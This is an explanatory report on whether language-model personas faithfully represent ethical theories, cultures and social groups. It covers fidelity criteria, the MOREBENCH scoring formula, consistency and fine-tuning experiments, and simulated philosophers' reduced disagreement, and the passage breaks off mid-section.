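# How faithfully language models speak for ethical theories, cultures, religions and social groups

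## What would count as a faithful persona?

Persona prompting is the practice of telling a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as somebody else. The somebody may be a type of thinker (a Kantian, a utilitarian), a member of a nation or a religion, a patient with a disability, or one particular person whose details the user supplies. The instruction goes into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it produces an answer. Nothing inside the model changes. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were, and the next user can ask the same model for a different character. A prompt of this kind can be very short:

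> You are a Kantian ethicist on a hospital committee. Judge each policy by whether it treats every patient as an end and never merely as a means. Say which policy you support and why.

A persona is the character, viewpoint or group membership that a prompt assigns to the model. These prompts vary widely across published studies. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies and found instructions such as "You are a conservative person", "Your race is Black" and "Speak like Muhammad Ali". Other studies write the prompt in the first person, as if a user were introducing herself, or give the model a row of survey data.

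Researchers use personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, and teachers use them in ethics classes. A third use is deliberation. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, which stages debates on medical dilemmas among personas with different normative outlooks. Each persona's moral commitments, preferred questions and reading list are stored in a plain text file that anyone can edit. In the test case, six personas debated four possible rules for allocating ventilators in a pandemic ward that had too few. They made opening statements, rebutted one another and voted by secret ballot.

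Zohny ran the debate twice, with four personas on both panels: a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. The first panel also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whom a Kantian deontologist and a legal specialist replaced on the second. Both panels voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by prognosis and breaks ties with a lottery weighted slightly toward health workers and people from deprived areas. However, the coalitions and arguments differed between the two panels.

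A hospital could learn something from this about Catholic or Kantian thinking only if the Catholic and Kantian personas were faithful. Fidelity is how closely a persona's answers and reasons match those of the theory or people it stands for. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the experiment, Zohny asks who decides whether a persona is representative and suggests some form of peer review. Reviewers would first have to agree on what to compare the persona with.

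### Theories, groups and traditions

A portrayal of an ethical theory can be judged against texts and arguments, but it still requires choosing which version of the theory to portray. Kant is the standard example. Some moral philosophers distinguish Kant's ethics, which is what he wrote and concluded, from Kantian ethics, a theory in his spirit that may depart from his views. Allen Wood, a leading Kant scholar, sets out the distinction in "Reason," the opening chapter of his book *Kantian Ethics*. According to Indiana University's page on the book, Wood modifies Kant's conclusions where they seem inconsistent with Kant's own basic principles.

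A persona can be faithful to a theory and still disagree with most of its adherents (the real people who hold a theory, belong to a tradition or are members of a group). Kant, for example, held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. According to *Lies* (Wood, 2012), most Kantians who have dealt with the topic distance themselves from Kant's strictest statements, usually because they think those statements do not follow from his principles. A persona that forbids the lie therefore follows Kant's text but disagrees with most Kantians, though one that permits it may have the better Kantian argument. So disagreement with a survey of Kantians would not show that a persona was unfaithful.

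Some researchers test personas against the theory directly. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses 360 test items, each paired with the answer expected from a rational agent who holds the theory. A utilitarian persona, for instance, should reject the statement that people should always follow a precise set of moral rules, even when breaking them would do less harm. This standard is clear but perhaps too simple, because the expected answer belongs to one branch of utilitarianism. Rule utilitarians think people should follow the rules that do the most good overall, and some of them would accept the statement.

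When a persona represents an ethical theory, its reasons matter at least as much as its verdict. ADEPT's consequentialist voted for one ventilator rule on the first panel and another on the second, after the legal specialist's arguments led it to count lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust as harms. This change was faithful to the theory, because a consequentialist should change its verdict when its forecast of the consequences changes. If the Kantian persona had switched sides because of the lawsuits, its vote might have looked respectable, but it would no longer have been reasoning as a Kantian.

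No text defines what a group such as Nigerians or nurses believes, so a faithful Nigerian persona has to reflect what Nigerians actually think, including their inconsistencies and mistakes. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 British and American adults a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because it is a hole, but many people say 27. The researchers gave the same puzzles to personas with an assigned level of reflectiveness, which failed to represent the human participants because they made too few mistakes. Fewer than one person in ten got full marks, but every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona did, including those the prompt described as unreflective. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced some of the human errors, but 49 to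 85% of their personas still had perfect scores.

A religious tradition has both kinds of standard. Scripture, law and teaching authorities settle part of what counts as its position, and scholarly argument settles more. But believers are also part of the tradition, and they do not always hold what their authorities teach. The Catholic bioethicist persona in ADEPT objected that actively withdrawing a ventilator comes too close to intentional killing. A reviewer could check that objection against Church documents and moral theology, or could ask Catholics. If the two checks give different results, the persona's writer has to say which one it was meant to pass.

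In practice the targets get mixed. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a system for classroom discussion, reports that in pilot sessions a bare instruction like "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced underspecified answers in vague or complex language. The team turned each theory into a student with a name and a background, such as Hoon Park, a deontologist who studies philosophy and knows some political science. They then agreed among themselves on three general ideas that each persona should contribute at every stage. A biography may well make the answers more concrete, but it also adds a second target, because the persona can now misrepresent philosophy students as well as Kant.

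Researchers often don't clearly specify whom their personas should represent. Of the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no sociodemographic attribute in the main text.

### Algorithmic fidelity

Most of the vocabulary for measuring fidelity comes from survey research, and much of it goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper about the now long-obsolete GPT-3. Argyle, Busby and colleagues wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, covering politics, race, sex, income and age ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). GPT-3 then continued the text with an answer. The resulting answers formed a "silicon sample", meant to stand in for the human one. Whether it can do so depends on what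 they called "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context within a model mirror those within human subpopulations. They proposed four criteria for it.

1. Social Science Turing Test: readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
2. Backward Continuity: readers can infer key facts about the backstory from the response.
3. Forward Continuity: the response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
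4. Pattern Correspondence: the responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as comparable human data.

In the first of three studies in "Out of One, Many", GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Then 2,873 people read lists by GPT-3 and by humans, and guessed whether a person had written each one. They thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

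That result passes the first criterion, although four words give a reader very little evidence. The first three criteria all concern whether a response is plausible, and a stereotype is very plausible. The second may even favor caricature, because a list containing only Republican clichés is the easiest to trace to a Republican. Only the fourth, Pattern Correspondence, requires comparing the model's responses with what the group's members said. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of the four. They wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, though later users of silicon samples have not always been as careful.

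### Four levels of fidelity

More recent work examines which features of the human answers a set of personas reproduces. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) distinguish three levels, and other researchers add a fourth. An invented survey can distinguish all four. People rate their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Half answer 1 to both, and half answer 5 to both.

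Item-mean fidelity requires the personas' average answer to each question to match the group's average. The average here is 3, so a set of personas that all answer 3 passes, even though no member of the group gave that answer.

Distributional fidelity also requires the spread of answers to match, including minority answers. Half the personas must now answer 1 and half must answer 5 on each question. Failure at this level is flattening, the term used in later sections for the loss of real variety within a group.

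Structural fidelity means reproducing which views go together and which groups resemble or differ from each other. Suppose half of a real group answers 1 to each of two questions and the other half answers 5 to both. Personas could match the spread of answers on each question but pair the answers at random, so that half of them answer 1 to one question and 5 to the other.

Individual fidelity applies when each persona is based on one person, and requires the persona to give that person's own answers. If the personas reproduce every person's full set of answers but assign them to the wrong people, they meet the first three levels but not this one.

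Failures at the structural level are easy to miss because the answers to each question can look fine on their own. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests for them by treating each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measuring how far real people are from the nearest generated respondent. The score focuses on people who are hard to match and divides their distance by the same distance between real people. A score of 1 means the generated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. On the American part of the World Values Survey, six models, including gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude generator that draws each answer separately from the human percentages, without preserving which views go together, scored 1.16.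 A statistical model that also reproduces the relationships between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

Both generators had access to the human answers they were imitating, so they are benchmarks more than competitors. Even so, the language models did worse than the generator with no structure. Some matched or slightly beat it when they were larger, reasoned more or had a full record of a persona's earlier answers, but none matched the generator that models pairs in any setting.

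What a persona must reproduce depends on its use. Someone estimating average support for a policy needs only the mean answer to each question. Someone measuring the size of a dissenting minority needs the full distribution of answers, and someone studying which attitudes cluster needs to know how answers to different questions correlate. A panel like ADEPT's is an awkward case because its single disability-rights advocate casts one vote, which cannot show a split among disabled people, however good the prompt.

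### Accuracy can reward the worse portrait

Scoring a persona by how often its answer matches a real person's can give a higher score to a persona that misrepresents the group, even in very simple cases. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and nothing in the prompt indicates who is on which side. A persona that always says yes matches 60% of individuals. A persona that says yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split, but its expected match rate is only 52%, because it and the person both say yes 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say no 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

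The second persona represents the group accurately and the first leaves out the minority, yet the first scores eight points higher. The same happens with any majority short of unanimity. If a share *p* of the group gives the majority answer, a persona that always gives that answer scores *p*, while one that answers at random in the group's proportions scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference, (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), is always positive and is largest at a 75/25 split, where the scores are 75% and 62.5%.

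The distortion grows with the number of questions. If a group splits 60/40 on each of ten unrelated questions, about six in a thousand real members hold the majority view on all ten, as the majority persona does. If a neighboring group splits 40/60 on the same questions, the two groups' majority personas disagree on every question, although the real gap on each is 20 points.

Surveys with longer answer scales have the same problem. Ahn and colleagues write each answer as the item mean plus the person's deviation from it. A predictor that gives everyone the item mean is wrong only by that deviation, which is small wherever people broadly agree, so it can look accurate while containing no information about any individual. A model should therefore have to beat that predictor before anyone claims it is faithful to individuals. Ahn and colleagues compared the two on four public datasets, and the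 item mean outscored the language model on all of them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, likewise found that answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini were close to what is typical for a profile and only weakly related to the actual person behind it.

Few studies have tested the higher levels. Ahn and colleagues collected 77 papers on language models as substitutes for human participants and coded the 52 empirical ones that support the practice. Thirty-five tested only item means, and eleven tested distributions. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, but none of these reported the item-mean predictor as a baseline. Ahn and colleagues did not code for structural fidelity. Their coding was strict (a paper that plotted its distributions without reporting a statistic counted under item means), and it left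 out 16 critical papers, so these figures describe only the evidence offered by supporters. A paper that tests a level may also find that the model falls short of it. For example, one of the eleven, a set of replications by Cui and colleagues, found that GPT-4's answers had a standard deviation 45% smaller than people's.

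## Can a model reason as a Kantian, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist would?

A language model asked to reason as a Kantian can fail in the same ways as a philosophy student. It may misunderstand the theory. It may state the theory correctly and apply it to one case but not to the next. Or it may apply the theory consistently until it leads to a conclusion most people find appalling, and then fall back on common sense. Stating a theory, applying it consistently and accepting its unpopular conclusions are separate abilities, so a test of one is poor evidence for the others.

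To spot these failures, a reader needs a rough idea of what each theory requires. Kantians judge an act by the principle behind it. They hold that it is wrong to act on a principle that one could not consistently want everybody to act on, and wrong to use a person merely as a means. Kantian duties include helping others and developing one's own talents, so a Kantian cares about people's happiness but may not promote it by violating somebody's rights. In act utilitarianism, which philosophers associate with Jeremy Bentham, the right act is the one with the best balance of good over bad for everyone affected, counting each person equally. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. The right act is what a person with virtues such as courage, honesty and justice would do in the circumstances. Working that out takes practical wisdom, a trained sense of what matters in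 the case at hand.

Two other theories appear in the tests below. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, morality consists of the rules that rational, self-interested bargainers would agree to.

Some errors are easy to catch. A utilitarian persona should not favor the user's family simply because they are family. A Scanlonian persona should not add up small benefits to many people until they outweigh a grave burden on one, because contractualism compares individual complaints rather than summing them. A Gauthierian persona should not appeal to compassion, because the theory's imagined bargainers have no compassion. Virtue ethics is harder to check, because a persona can sound right by listing the relevant virtues without doing the more difficult work of deciding between them when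 they conflict.

### Prompts that define the theory wrongly

Sometimes researchers misdescribe the theory themselves. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) defines deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's, as judging acts by "a set of well-established rules". That fits some deontologists but not Kant, for whom a rule has no moral authority just because it is established. He requires agents to ask whether the principle they are acting on could hold for everyone, and many established rules would fail that test.

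In one of their scenarios, a manager must enforce a company policy that requires firing employees after repeated violations, but the employee is remorseful and in difficult personal circumstances. Under the "well-established rules" definition, the policy alone is almost enough reason to fire the employee. A Kantian might also fire the employee, but would need a further reason, perhaps that the employee accepted the terms and others have lost their jobs under them. Nokhiz and colleagues used the definition to write their questions and did not show it to the models. If someone put it in a persona prompt, they would be asking the model to follow rules without the reasons a Kantian would need, and a judge model using the same definition would then rate the answers as faithfully Kantian.

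Longer definitions can mix the views of different philosophers. The deontological "constitution" in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, a list of ten principles for training a model, opens with recognizably Kantian language about persons and categorical norms. It then adds Scanlon's principle of reasonable rejection and allows exceptions in catastrophes, which Kant did not. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shown the text without its labels, both rated it ten out of ten as a statement of deontology. That score is fair for a summary of deontological theories as a group, but a model that followed all ten principles would not be reasoning as any particular deontologist does.

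### Applying a definition that the prompt supplies

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes a separate set of 150 dilemmas called MoReBench-Theory, with 30 for each of the five theories above. The model receives a dilemma, the name of a theory and a paragraph defining it, and must give its reasoning and a decision. An expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing at least 20 things a good answer should contain or avoid, and a second expert reviewed it. Each item has a weight from −3 to +3. A judge model, GPT-oss-120b, decided which items each answer met. On a sample from the main benchmark, this judge matched an expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did.

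*MOREBENCH* tested fourteen models in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Its main results are for the "thinking", the text a reasoning model generates before its answer, though final answers scored higher. The table gives the mean scores out of 100.

| Theory | Thinking | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
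| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

The final answers are the better guide to a persona's quality, because they are what a user reads and because the researchers generally had only summaries of the thinking for closed models such as GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for virtue ethics on its thinking and 74.6 on its answers. The low thinking score probably reflects thin summaries more than a poor grasp of Aristotle. In the final answers, virtue ethics trails Kantian ethics by four points, about half the gap in the thinking. Contractarianism is still clearly behind Kantian ethics, but the gap varies by model. GPT-5 scored 81.3 on Kantian and 78.3 on contractarian reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 73.2 and 55.6.

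The benchmark's creators suggest that models do better with Kant's and Bentham's theories because these are more common in academic writing, or because training on human preferences applies them indirectly. Either could be true. However, each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own rubrics, and the statistical comparison controlled for differences between models but not for the difficulty of the rubrics. If the contractarian rubrics were unusually demanding, the same pattern would appear.

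### One score worked by hand

The researchers printed one rubric in full. It comes from the main benchmark, whose rubrics are meant to be neutral between theories, but the scoring works the same way. In its scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must choose between continuing, for research that could help treat oxygen deprivation, and turning back because a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. Alex's friend Maya, the team's physiologist, wants to continue.

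The rubric has 18 desirable items with a combined weight of 45, such as stating the central dilemma (+3) and noticing that the grant is at risk (+2). The two undesirable items, weighted −3 each, are claiming that one option is universally correct and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya. The absolute values of the weights add up to 51.

One hypothetical answer earns 29 of the 45 desirable points. It lays out the dilemma, includes the point that illness in the strongest climber is a bad sign for everyone, and defends a clear conclusion. It leaves out the possible medical treatment, the grant, everyone's reputation, the burden of caring for Alex, and Maya's wishes. It doesn't suggest abandoning Alex, but it says that turning back is always right.

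The published formula is

*s* = Σ sgn(*p*) · *r* · *p* / Σ |*p*|

where *p* is an item's weight, sgn(*p*) is its sign, and *r* is 1 if the answer fulfills the item and −1 if it does not. A sign multiplied by its own number is never negative, so fulfilling an undesirable item raises the score. The invented answer gets (29 + 3 − 16 − 3)/51, or about 25%. If it dropped the claim that turning back is always right, it would get (29 − 16 − 3 − 3)/51, or about 14%, and so would lose points for removing a mistake.

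This contradicts the description that accompanies the formula, in which an answer with every desirable item and no undesirable ones scores 100, the reverse scores 0, and each undesirable item lowers the score. In the appendix, the team explains why it departed from an earlier medical benchmark's formula but does not resolve the conflict.

The description makes sense if an answer gets credit for each item it handles correctly, including each mistake it avoids. The invented answer then scores 32/51 (63%), and would score 35/51 (69%) without the categorical claim. The published results fit this reading. On the main benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking satisfied at most about a third of the criteria in every category except avoiding harm. The printed formula would give it a negative score, but its published score is 36.1.

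The example also shows that the scoring rewards coverage. An answer gains points for every consideration it mentions, and longer answers can mention more. When philosophers wrote the best arguments they could in around 500 words for 30 cases from the main benchmark, they averaged 53 out of 100 for one conclusion and 55 for the opposite one. The models' final answers averaged 72 on that benchmark, but they were much longer, so the higher score is weak evidence that the models reason better than the philosophers.

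A Kantian score of 77 means that, with a definition of Kantian ethics in the prompt, the average final answer covered about three quarters of what a philosopher was looking for, by weight. This is good evidence that these models could work with a theory once it had been explained. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a short instruction such as "answer as a Kantian", which leaves the model to supply the definition. It also doesn't show whether the same persona would decide a similar case on the same grounds the next day.

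### Do a persona's verdicts hold together?

Nokhiz and colleagues tested consistency directly. They wrote four scenarios and, for each of three theories, three phrasings of the question. They gave these to three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20b). With help from Gemini, human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then checked pairs of answers for conflicts.

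The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from seven of nine pairs of answers, all about one scenario under one theory. Adding up the results for all scenarios gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%: nine under deontology, seven under utilitarianism and three under virtue ethics.

Even some of those 19 are doubtful, because the three framings of a question are often not equivalent. In the scenario behind the 78%, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One deontological framing is about whether this lie is morally correct, and includes the objection that it violates a universal duty to tell the truth. Another is about whether telling her the truth is morally correct, and includes the objection that doing so would put rigid adherence to a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable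 person.

The utilitarian framings have a more serious problem, because they change the facts. In one version of a scenario about library funding, funding small rural branches would bring benefits that outweigh added convenience for city residents. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use across the city. A good utilitarian should approve of the first plan and be suspicious of the second. Llama's answers moved a little in that direction, but the researchers counted the pair as a contradiction.

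The translation into logic created part of that contradiction. Llama called funding the rural branches "morally justifiable" and a morally correct decision, but the translation made it obligatory. An obligation to fund them would forbid favoring the busy branches, which conflicts with Llama's other answer, but there is no conflict if funding them is merely justifiable. In the dementia case, the researchers inferred inconsistency because two conditions for moral correctness differed in meaning, but two different statements can both be true. For virtue ethics, they describe a conflict between two of Llama's answers about the remorseful employee, although their table records no conflicts for Llama in that scenario.

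Llama seems to have given the same kind of cautious, balanced advice whatever theory the question suggested. When the question about the lie appealed to a universal duty of truthfulness, Llama concluded that whether the lie was right depends on "the motivations and consequences". When the questions about the remorseful employee appealed to mercy and to integrity, Llama said in both answers that the right decision depended partly on the company's values, which is not how a virtue ethicist would decide. This suggests that wording a question in a theory's terms isn't enough to make a small model reason from the theory. The result isn't quite a failure of a persona, since no prompt named a theory or told the model to adopt one.

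A better consistency test would assign the model a theory, keep the act and the facts fixed, and change only the wording. It would also compare the reasons given for each verdict, because the model can reach the same verdict twice for incompatible reasons.

### Training a theory into a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Unlike persona prompting, it changes the model's weights, so it might produce a more stable Kantian or utilitarian. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* tried this with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, after training it to be helpful without any concern for safety. The study used four constitutions, of which three were consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical. The fourth, "subordinate", drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and told the model to serve ends that humans set.

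For each constitution, a larger model criticized unsafe replies to harmful requests using the ten principles, then rewrote them. A request for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation produced four refusals with different reasons. The deontological reply cited each person's inviolable dignity, for example, and the virtue-ethical one cited honesty and integrity. Each version of Mistral then trained on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Afterwards it answered the 360 persona statements, 100 on each of the three theories and 60 on deference to authority. None of the statements resembled the training examples.

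The researchers summarized the results with a score based on two rankings. The first ranks a model's agreement with its own theory against its agreement with the other three outlooks. The second ranks all four models by their agreement with that theory's statements. In each ranking, first place earns four points and last place earns one, so the maximum score is eight. The deontological model came second in both, which gave it three points each time and a total of six. It agreed more often with virtue ethics than with deontology, and the virtue-ethical model agreed with deontology more often than the deontological model did.

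Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and this score also ignores the model's starting point. The paper's appendix has a more informative measure, "constitutional voice", which is the change in a model's agreement with its own theory minus the average change for the other three outlooks. The table compares the two measures for the models trained on a broad mix of harmful requests.

| Constitution | Agreement with own theory, before and after | Rank score (maximum 8) | Voice (points) |
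|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 61% → 82% | 8 | +49.1 |
| Virtue-ethical | 93% → 90% | 8 | −0.4 |
| Deontological | 63% → 63% | 6 | +20.4 |
| Subordinate | 57% → 33% | 4 | +16.7 |

The consequentialist result is convincing. Training made Mistral agree much more with utilitarian statements and lowered its agreement with deontological ones from 63% to 13%. The virtue-ethical model has the same perfect rank score, even though training slightly lowered its agreement with virtue ethics. That agreement was already near the maximum before training, since most people and most chatbots will agree that one should strive for honesty and courage.

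The deontological model's agreement with deontology did not change. Its positive voice comes mostly from the utilitarian statements, where agreement dropped from 61% to 16%. For two other versions, the harmful requests used in training all concerned harassment or illegal acts. These versions agreed with 96% and 94% of the deontological statements, so a narrower set of examples had a much larger effect. The subordinate model's low figure reflects hedging more than disagreement.

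The subordinate models' answers also reveal a flaw in the questionnaire. The two that were trained on narrow sets of requests agreed with 79% and 73% of the deontological statements, more than the broadly trained deontological model did. In one published example, a subordinate model agreed that certain duties must always be upheld, whatever the consequences, and explained that its role was to fulfill its assigned duties without question. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted this as support for deontology. For Kant, duty binds people because their own reason gives them the moral law, which is close to the opposite of unquestioning obedience. The questionnaire therefore repeats the faulty definitions' confusion between duty and rule-following.

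### Rewarding good arguments

Training can also blur the differences between theories. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a model for arguing well without giving it theory-specific answers to imitate. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They asked Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, to argue each dilemma from Kantian, utilitarian, virtue-ethical, care-ethical and social-contract perspectives. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and compared them in pairs, and the winning arguments earned a higher reward.

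The model's style changed markedly between its first and second pass through the dilemmas. Its sentences became shorter, words such as "must" and "should" became more common, and connectives like "because" and "though" became rarer. These changes were largely the same under all five assigned theories. Of the stylistic features that shifted reliably, 86% moved in the same direction under every theory, and only two clearly reversed, both under Kantian prompts.

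Meanwhile, Kantian vocabulary became slightly less frequent under Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. Answers in general grew from about 780 to 1,078 words over the course of training, so if the Kantian ones grew at that rate, each may have contained slightly more Kantian words than before, spread over more text. Vocabulary is also a crude measure, since a good Kantian argument need not mention the categorical imperative. Still, the reward did not push the Kantian persona toward more distinctively Kantian language. It gave every persona the same confident manner, and a reader could easily mistake the utilitarian persona's more frequent use of "must" for moral conviction.

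De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the model's consistency on other dilemmas, this time without assigning a theory. Reversing the order of the two options, a morally irrelevant change, flipped its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% after. But when the model read about the same conflict from each party's side, it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often after training (44.0% of cases) as before (45.3%). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

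The results on siding with the narrator matter most for a model meant to reason as a Kantian. A principle that could hold for everyone has to give the same verdict whichever party describes the quarrel. A model whose verdict changes with the narrator isn't applying such a principle, even if its verdict stays the same when the options are reordered. Consistency under reordering is therefore necessary for a faithful persona, but it is a fairly weak requirement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, made verdicts even more consistent under reordering, with flips in just 2.1% of cases.

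The results of the two training experiments are compatible. The models' stated beliefs moved apart when the training examples differed by theory, and the personas came to sound alike when one reward applied to all the theories. Someone training a more faithful Kantian persona should therefore reward Kantian reasons, not just arguments that a judge model rates as persuasive.

### Unpopular conclusions

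A persona is most likely to drift from its theory where the theory departs from what most people think, which is also where the theory is most distinctive. Consider a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Many utilitarians would oppose the killing because such secrets come out and destroy trust in hospitals. If the case rules this out, a utilitarian persona has to accept the killing, identify a harm that the case leaves open, or switch to rule utilitarianism. A persona that refuses because each patient has inviolable dignity is giving a Kantian reason.

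Kantian personas need similar care. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that a society about to disband should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. As with the lie to the murderer at the door, a persona of Kant should defend his strict view, while a persona of a present-day Kantian could appeal to human dignity to argue against it.

The experiments above test this ability only indirectly, and the dementia case comes closest. A strict Kantian would refuse to tell the comforting lie, while most people would probably tell it. One framing gave Llama 3.1 a premise that supports the strict answer, a universal duty to tell the truth regardless of the emotional outcome. Llama still replied that the lie could be "a morally justifiable act of compassion". Because the prompt did not ask it to speak as a Kantian, the reply shows its default tendency but not how firmly it would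 hold a Kantian role.

Some of the 360 persona statements also touch on unpopular conclusions, such as the one about following moral rules even when this causes more harm than breaking them. The consequentialist and deontological models usually responded as their theories require. But it is easy to agree that rules come before consequences when the question describes no particular person being hurt, and many people accept such a principle until they consider a case like the lie to the dying woman.

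Those models' training would not have prepared them for such cases either. Nearly all of their moral instruction came from refusing harmful requests, and the researchers note that all reasonable theories tend to recommend the same response to such requests. A consequentialist model learned to give consequentialist reasons for declining to help a thief, but it had little practice in reaching conclusions that a Kantian would reject, let alone ones that would shock the public.

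*MOREBENCH*'s scoring may even penalize such conclusions. One of its five categories rewards answers that give no illegal or harmful advice, and reviewers were to remove criteria that "assume controversial normative claims". Both rules make sense for a neutral benchmark. The published instructions for the theory set require the rubric's author to follow the assigned theory, but make no matching exception for the reviewer. A model that answers as an act utilitarian and recommends breaking the law to save lives could therefore lose points for being faithful to the theory.

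Another of the benchmark's experiments suggests that the difficulty is not a general inability to follow an argument. The researchers replaced models' own reasoning with arguments that philosophers had written for 30 dilemmas. When the inserted argument supported the model's original choice, GPT-oss-120b changed its decision 2% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 10%. When the argument supported the opposite choice, they switched 81% and 92% of the time, respectively. Both choices in these dilemmas were defensible, so the result may not extend to cases such as killing a patient for organs. It does imply that these models' verdicts depended heavily on which argument they were given. A persona could therefore reach an unwelcome conclusion of its theory if its own reasoning led there. Testing this would mean checking whether the reasoning keeps to the theory or reverts to ordinary morality partway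 through.

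## Do simulated philosophers disagree as real ones do?

Even a perfect Kantian persona would represent only a minority of philosophers. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, ran a 100-question survey that 1,785 academic philosophers completed. They divided almost evenly on ethics: 32% accepted or leaned toward deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, with some choosing more than one.

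Philosophers' views on different questions are also correlated. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists the strongest links from a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, tended to be cognitivists, who think moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Atheists tended to think that the mind is physical (0.39). A faithful set of philosopher personas would reproduce these correlations as well as the disagreements.

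The 2020 survey is a good benchmark mainly for analytic philosophers. About 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic, the questions leave out non-Western traditions, and only 23% of the people approached finished the survey.

### From a profile to an answer

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected 277 public profiles from PhilPeople, the directory linked to PhilPapers, and 5,281 survey answers from the same philosophers. They turned each profile into a persona prompt that stated where the philosopher works, where and when they earned a PhD, up to five areas of specialization and up to eight other interests. The prompts did not mention religion, politics or philosophical tradition. The model then received a survey question with its possible answers and had to reply only with a stance, such as "Accept: physicalism".

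To compare the answers, the researchers scored rejecting a view as 0, leaning against it as 0.25, being agnostic as 0.5, leaning toward it as 0.75 and accepting it as 1. When a question offered three or more views, they included only one of them in the analysis.

They ran these prompts on six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from late 2025 and have newer successors. The seventh model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B they had trained further on philosophers' answers. The last column of the table gives the strongest correlation between any detail in a profile and any philosophical view. That detail is usually a specialism.

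| Respondents | Average variance per question | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, full 2020 survey | not reported | 0.29 |
| Philosophers, sample of 277 | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

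### Less disagreement

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer. If half of a group leans toward a view and half leans against it, the variance is 0.0625, almost exactly the human average. An 88 to 12 split between the same two answers gives GPT-5.1's variance, and a 78 to 22 split gives Claude's. On ten questions, Claude gave every persona the same answer. One of these was whether there is any philosophical knowledge, and 56% of real respondents answered "a lot" and 33% "a little".

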